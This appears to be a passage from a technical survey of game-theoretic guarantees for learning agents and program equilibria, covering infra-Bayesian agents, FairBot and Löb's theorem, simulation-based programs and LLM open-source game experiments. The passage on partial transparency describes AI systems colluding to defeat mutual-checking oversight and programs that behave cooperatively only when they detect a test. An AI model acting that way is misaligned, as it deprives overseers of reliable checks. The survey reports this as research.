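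In one experiment, an infra-Bayesian agent knew only that one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both probabilities could change every round. It always pulled the second arm, which loses at most 0.3 per round relative to the first. Always pulling the first could lose 0.5 per round. The experiment compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, which makes the contrast less informative. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with that arm even if the first kept paying more, so its regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

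In Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, the agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, taking only one box when accuracy was above 55%. The agent had nothing to learn, because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and calculated the predictor's response to each candidate policy. The result shows that the program can represent and solve the problem.

The third experiment had two arms, one that paid out 30% of the time and one that paid out 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm could also give a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents chose whatever looked best under their priors.

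| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent when its prior was badly wrong but didn't help when the prior was accurate. In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent.

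### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use hypotheses that do not describe the environment at all. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent chooses an option too, and estimates what it will earn. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
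- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

A hypothesis whose promised rewards are accurate can therefore promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely often. Suppose option A always pays ½, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A deterministic agent could not consistently choose the better option even if it knew both payoffs in advance, because the option it rejected would always pay more. But the hypothesis "choose A and expect ½" is always right. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least ½, and the agent can earn that much only by choosing A in nearly every round.

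Its external regret is still ½ per round, because B would have yielded 1 each time. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement, partly because it can conflict with earning more. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability $p$ earns $¼+p/2$ when it one-boxes and $p/4$ more than that when it two-boxes. Always one-boxing therefore earns ¾ with a regret of ¼, while never one-boxing earns only ¼ but has no regret.

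Such an agent can be built by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(ni^2)$ in round $n$ for the $i$-th on the list, so that it can bid again after losing its wealth.

Suppose the first hypothesis promises and delivers 0.6, while the second promises 0.9 but delivers 0.5. Once the first has enough to bid its full 0.6, the second loses at least 0.1 each time it wins the bidding. The second's allowance adds up to only about 2.4 over 10,000 rounds, so the agent follows it in at most about 30 of them.

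Except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis a program can compute within some time limit must itself run longer than that limit, though only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The guarantee also holds only asymptotically. It covers only rewards in the current round, so such an agent would learn to defect against tit-for-tat, although steady cooperation earns more.

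### Play between inductive agents

If two copies of a deterministic inductive agent play the prisoner's dilemma and see the same history, they test each hypothesis at the same time. Whenever they test the hypothesis "cooperate and expect a reward of 2", both cooperate and both receive 2. If this hypothesis is in their hypothesis class, both copies have to earn 2 on average, so they learn to cooperate.

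For agents that are not copies, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a much weaker result. Each agent earns at least what it could guarantee with a fixed action, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The guarantee cannot be much stronger, because for nearly every pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of inductive agents converges to that pattern or to one arbitrarily close to it.

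Steady cooperation is one such pattern. In the proof's construction, both agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate a reward of, say, 1.5. Occasionally one of them tests defection, and the other defects in the same round. These tests yield a reward of only 1, so the agents may forever reject hypotheses that recommend defection and promise more than 1.5.

The agents have to coordinate these tests. If one tested defection at a random time while the other cooperated, it would earn 3 and could no longer reject the advice. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that two independently designed agents will cooperate.

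### Simple agents in complex environments

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study an agent that keeps only a short summary of its history. The designer fixes in advance how the agent updates the summary. The agent then uses a form of Q-learning, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, to estimate the value of each action given the summary. For $S$ possible summaries and $A$ actions, its regret relative to a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

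$$\big(\sqrt{SA}+\tau_\pi\big)T^{4/5}+\bar\Delta\,T+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau_\pi^5,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The averaging time $\tau_\pi$ measures how long one has to follow $\pi$, from any starting history, before its average reward is close to its long-run average. The distortion $\bar\Delta$ is the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories with the same summary, over planning horizons of at least $\tau_\pi$. The bound does not depend on how complex the environment is.

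In one example, an agent runs a service station where each customer pays \$1. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and slow service costs nothing, but slow service makes future customers less likely to come. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present. The agent eventually learned to use fast service, which earns up to \$0.50 per step. Two simpler agents, one of which tested small increases in the use of fast service, never switched from slow service.

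The bound takes extremely long to become informative. Rewards cannot exceed 1, but with 10 summaries, 2 actions, an averaging time of 10 and no distortion, the full bound stays above 1 per step for more than $10^{18}$ steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are weak and use them for qualitative insight. In the service example, the agent took much longer to improve with the schedule they analysed than with one they had tuned.

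The theorem still makes the independence assumption, because it measures $\pi$'s long-run reward in an environment whose response to each history and action is fixed. It therefore does not show what two copies of $\pi$ would earn, and neither does the theorem about Thompson samplers.

Learning copies also tend to make the bound vacuous. Suppose the summary records only the last joint move in the prisoner's dilemma. Two histories can end in the same joint move, but the copy may be about to cooperate after one and defect after the other. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, this changes the next reward by ⅔. If later rewards are the same, the distortion is at least ⅔. The full bound multiplies distortion by 3, so it allows a loss of 2 per step, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 1. A richer summary could reduce the distortion, but to predict a copy it might have to record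 everything the copy has learned. The averaging time may also be infinite, since a copy with a long history can take arbitrarily long to change its behaviour.

Copies that share random numbers and see the same rewards are an exception, because each in effect faces a simple environment that repeats its move. In that environment the distortion is zero and always cooperating earns 2, so the theorem implies that both copies eventually learn to cooperate.

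### Comparing the guarantees

| | Infra-Bayesianism | Bounded inductive rationality | Q-learning with a short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | Reward close to the comparator's or better, with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ for some classes | Average reward at least matches reliable promises, in the limit | Reward close to the comparator's, apart from distortion |
| **Comparator** | The best worst case under any true hypothesis | Promises that hold up when the agent tests them | Other policies' long-run rewards in the same environment |
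| **Prisoner's dilemma against a copy that always acts alike** | 2, if the class includes the hypothesis that moves match | 2, if the class includes "cooperate and expect 2" | 2 |
| **Cost in caution** | High if the worst case rarely happens | None built in, but the agent ignores later rounds | None, and exploration can be dangerous |
| **Cost in computation** | Polynomial in a special case, NP-hard in slightly more general ones | Slightly more than the hypotheses need | Low per step, but the proven learning time is enormous |

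Infra-Bayesianism fits best when a designer can state true and useful facts about the other agents, such as that they reciprocate within one round. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees very little. Inductive agents do not need such facts, only advice that is reliable when they follow it. Dong and colleagues' bound suits a complicated environment that does not respond to which program the agent runs.

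## Guarantees for programs that can read each other

An agent's action can be evidence about what its copy will do, but it cannot affect the copy. If the agents are programs that can read each other's source code before acting, however, a player who submits a different program can change how the other program responds. Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can then be stable without anyone treating an action as evidence, unlike in an embedded equilibrium.

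In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004 for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player could gain by submitting a different one. The actions these programs output need not be an equilibrium of the game in which players choose actions directly.

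### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

The simplest way to make cooperation stable is to use a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described programs of this kind in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

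If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is stable, although it is not even a correlated equilibrium of the original game.

This equilibrium is fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) gives the example of a player who adds a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. The two programs still work the same way, but their texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if one program is in C++ and the other in Python.

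A player could add a list of other acceptable program texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and those programs would have to accept the player's program in return. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce. The answer depends on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to if it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player can always defect. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state the theorem, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that meet two conditions:

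- The players could produce these payoffs by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary.
- Each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

No other payoffs are possible. The theorem restricts which programs the players may submit, to exclude ones that never stop running.

The construction generalizes CliqueBot. Each program checks whether the others are the agreed ones and, if so, plays its part of the agreement. If one player has submitted a different program, the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff.

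With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the row player cooperates with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, their payoffs are

$$1+2q-p \quad\text{and}\quad 1+2p-q.$$

Both players' expected payoffs are at least 1 if neither player's probability of cooperating is more than twice the other's, so every such pair of probabilities is stable. Examples include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and an agreement in which the row player always cooperates and the column player cooperates 60% of the time, which gives them 1.2 and 2.4 respectively.

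The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. If each player submits a CliqueBot-like program whose agreement favours that player, the programs' texts do not match, and both players get 1.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. But if each program runs the other to find out what it does, neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers.

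If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to commit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement $P$ is provable in the system, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove $P$ itself. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself.

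1. Construct a sentence $S$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ is provable, then $P$".
2. A proof of $S$ would also make it possible to prove that $S$ is provable, by checking the proof line by line. Together, these two facts would give a proof of $P$.
3. So if $S$ is provable, $P$ is provable, and by assumption $P$ is then true.
4. That is exactly what $S$ asserts, so the argument so far is a proof of $S$.
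5. By step 2, there is therefore also a proof of $P$.

For FairBot, let $A$ be the statement that the row player's FairBot cooperates, and $B$ the statement that the column player's does.

1. If $A$ is provable, the column player's FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so $B$ is true. Likewise, if $B$ is provable, then $A$ is true.
2. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would give a proof of each. So if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, both are true.
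3. These steps use only the programs' source code and basic logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove this conclusion too.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "$A$ and $B$".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot will face defection in return and get 1 instead of 2.

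The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

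PrudentBot needs an extra axiom to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in Peano arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot therefore has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

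### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. When $k$ is very small, two such programs defect because no proof is short enough. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Suppose a statement $p(k)$ depends on a number $k$, and the system can prove the following for all $k$: if $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$ is true. If $f$ grows fast enough, the system can prove $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold.

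It follows that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate if $k$ is large enough. The same holds for two programs with different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirmed such results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Critch had assumed that the work the formal system needs to verify a proof is proportional to the proof's length. The paper proved a weaker bound for one specific system, in which the work grows as a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this bound is enough. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months. The Lean checker verified every theorem, so readers don't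 have to trust the models to accept the proofs.

Neither Critch's theorem nor the Lean proof establishes how large $k$ has to be. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem, along with whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. A designer therefore cannot yet tell whether a limit such as a million characters is enough. A naive search also takes far too long. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than $10^{147}$ strings of 100 characters to check, so a practical program would need a much better way to find proofs.

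### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that even very simple programs of this kind can be hard to predict. One example is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). It defects only if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that the other program will defect, so it seems more generous than FairBot.

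If $k$ is only 10, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because even the simple proof that DefectBot defects is longer than 10 characters. If $k$ is a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

Two CUPODs with a large proof-search limit defect against each other. CUPOD is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so making the same exchange throughout the proof that two FairBots cooperate gives a proof that two CUPODs defect. With a very small limit, neither CUPOD would find this proof, so both would cooperate. The larger limit makes them better able to reason about each other but reduces each player's payoff from 2 to 1.

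Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled this for their formal system, assuming that both programs have the same limit. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, while CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot will defect. These searches are mirror images too, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CUPOD would cooperate, yet CUPOD would defect, which is impossible. So both searches fail. FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

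The following table shows the row program's payoff against each column program when $k$ is large.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Cooperation by simulation

Proving anything about what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice, but running the network is easy. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat.

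The probability $\varepsilon$ ensures that two such programs stop. Each program that runs has a chance of $\varepsilon$ of cooperating immediately, and otherwise it simulates the other. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the chain is 20 programs long on average, including the original, and is longer than 100 in only 0.6% of cases. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

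To see whether this is stable, suppose that the other program cooperates with probability $q$ every time it runs against this one. The simulating program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q$, so the other player earns

$$1+2\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\big)-q = 1+2\varepsilon+q(1-2\varepsilon).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below ½, the other player's payoff is highest at $q=1$, so the best reply is to always cooperate. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the other player earns 2 by always cooperating and 1.1 by always defecting. If $\varepsilon$ is above ½, the program cooperates so often regardless of $q$ that the other player earns more by defecting.

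Unlike FairBot, the simulating program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates 5% of the time, so it earns 0.95 on average instead of 1. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would reduce this loss, but the average chain would be 100 programs long.

### Simulation with more players

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts an average of 1.9 more simulations. After 20 levels there would be about 376,000 simulations, and the process may never end.

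Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, does not always work either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give every player 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

If player 2 takes 8 instead, it gets 11. To make this unprofitable, player 1 has to punish player 2 and player 3 has to stop giving, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it take 8, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 deviated first or is punishing player 3.

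Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program several times, removing some numbers from the start of the sequence so that the simulated programs get lower counts and the simulations are certain to end. The simulations work like an imaginary repeated game in which each program sees everything that happened in earlier rounds.

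With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes they can reach is still open. The researchers do prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, whatever the others do. The three-player example and the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here are both such games.

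### Cooperation between different kinds of programs

Two designers who both want cooperation may choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another. They also cooperate with a variant of FairBot that only has to prove that the other program will cooperate if the variant does. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

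Löb's theorem also applies to FairBot and the simulating program. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The simulating program either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so it cooperates too. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that the simulating program cooperates.

PrudentBot requires a small change, because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability $\varepsilon$. A PrudentBot that insisted on certain defection would not cooperate with it. PrudentBot must instead require a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with at least some threshold probability, which can be no higher than 95% when $\varepsilon=0.05$.

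Oesterheld's results mostly don't account for limits on the length of proofs. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, or even with its own copy, under such limits. PrudentBot has to prove that the other program defects against DefectBot, which means proving that a search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols fails. Nobody knows whether a proof of this can fit into $k$ symbols, and if it cannot, both programs defect.

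### Stability without optimality

A program equilibrium guarantees that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. The other program can read the new program and act differently in response, so the comparison accounts for the other player's reaction, as policy regret does. But it still assumes that each player's choice of program is independent of the other's. If the same designer chooses both programs, or if one player chooses after seeing the other's program, the comparison does not show what a different choice would have earned.

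An equilibrium program may also do badly against opponents it was not designed for. For example, FairBot earns less than DefectBot against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which one program of this kind could be optimal and ran into several obstacles. One is that no program is a best reply to every other. Two versions of CliqueBot with different comments show this, because only an exact copy of a version gets a payoff of 2 against it, and no program can be an exact copy of both.

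Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing DefectBot can do no better than defect. Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria for a set of eight programs, using the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. These include equilibria where both players are certain to cooperate, equilibria where both are certain to defect, and one where both randomize over three programs and both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every equilibrium where cooperation is certain, each player chooses FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

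The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. All the populations ended up cooperating fully, whatever mixture of the eight programs they started with. The result depends on which programs are available. When the researchers added one program that defects only against CUPOD and another that defects only against FairBot, 97.5% of populations ended up cooperating fully. The simulations do not show that real designers would also end up cooperating, because real designers could choose from a far wider range of programs.

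### Learned policies

Most learned policies depend on numerical parameters and not on readable code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, therefore study players who each choose a parameter $\theta$, where a fixed rule turns both parameters into both players' behaviour. In their main example, player $i$ cooperates with probability

$$\sigma(\theta_i+\gamma\,\theta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

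Here $\theta_j$ is the other player's parameter, and the coupling $\gamma$ measures how strongly each player responds to it.

Suppose both parameters start close to 0 and each player adjusts its own in small steps to increase its expected payoff. If a player raises its parameter slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises and the other player's rises $\gamma$ times as much. Since a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the other cooperates, the change increases its expected payoff if $2\gamma>1$. Selfish learners therefore begin to move towards cooperation if $\gamma$ is above ½, and towards defection if it is below.

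This threshold does not guarantee that the learners end up in an equilibrium. Suppose $\gamma=0.6$ and each player's parameter must stay between −5 and 5. If both parameters start at 0, both climb to 5 and each player earns almost exactly 2. But a player that then jumped to −5 would earn about 2.64, because the other would still cooperate 88% of the time. If $\gamma=1$, both players always have the same probability of cooperating, so no such jump is profitable. Todorov and colleagues' test for profitable jumps holds one player at the proposed parameter and checks the other's payoff across its whole parameter range.

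They also let a small neural network determine how each player responds to both parameters. The learners reached cooperation when they started with a coupling of 1.5, but often failed to when they started with no response to either parameter, even though the network could represent cooperation.

Players in this model cannot ignore each other, because the rule connects their behaviour whatever parameters they choose. In an ordinary program game, a player can always submit a program that does not read the other's code. The results therefore apply to learners whose policies already respond to one another, and do not explain why designers would build them that way.

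### Partial transparency and collusion

Outside a program game, a player may be able to learn only part of what the other's program does. Duclaux and colleagues study this by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other program might be. If each player can always change its program's action without changing what the other program observes, only pure Nash equilibria of the original game can be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

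Testing a program has this problem if the program can tell a test from the real game, because it could cooperate in every test and then defect in the real game. Oesterheld's simulating program would cooperate in response to the simulated cooperation, and the other player would get 3. This cannot happen in an ordinary program game because a program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game.

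Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the players' information reduced their uncertainty about the other program. In one version, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they were facing a program with which they would cooperate. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation required removing only 14% of the uncertainty when programs needed 50% confidence, but it required full transparency when they needed certainty.

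Cooperation between programs can be bad for everyone else. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or argue against one another, and these methods fail if the systems collude. Duclaux and colleagues model this collusion as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so their results suggest that letting AI systems learn more about one another can make oversight less reliable. Levine adds that people may be unable to detect the resulting agreements.

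### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict from each strategy's code whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when random strings replaced all the names in the code, so it was not just recognizing familiar strategies by name. Models made more errors on strategies that randomize.

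In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program for another ten rounds. Each pair did this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where this helped.

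The agents' programs became simpler over time, and many ended up resembling tit-for-tat. Agents told not to exploit others mostly defended themselves well and lost only moderately to the other types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled populations in which more successful types of agents became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximized their score took over.

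These experiments are only weak evidence about program equilibrium, because reciprocal strategies can support cooperation over repeated rounds even if no program reads another's code. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. A more direct test would have the models write programs for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is stable only if the programs respond to each other's code.

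In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the other players' code, write a program in response, and repeatedly revise it based on its score and on tests for programming errors. They report that this works in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The players in these tasks largely share the same interests, so the results do not show whether the programs could sustain cooperation when a player would gain by defecting.
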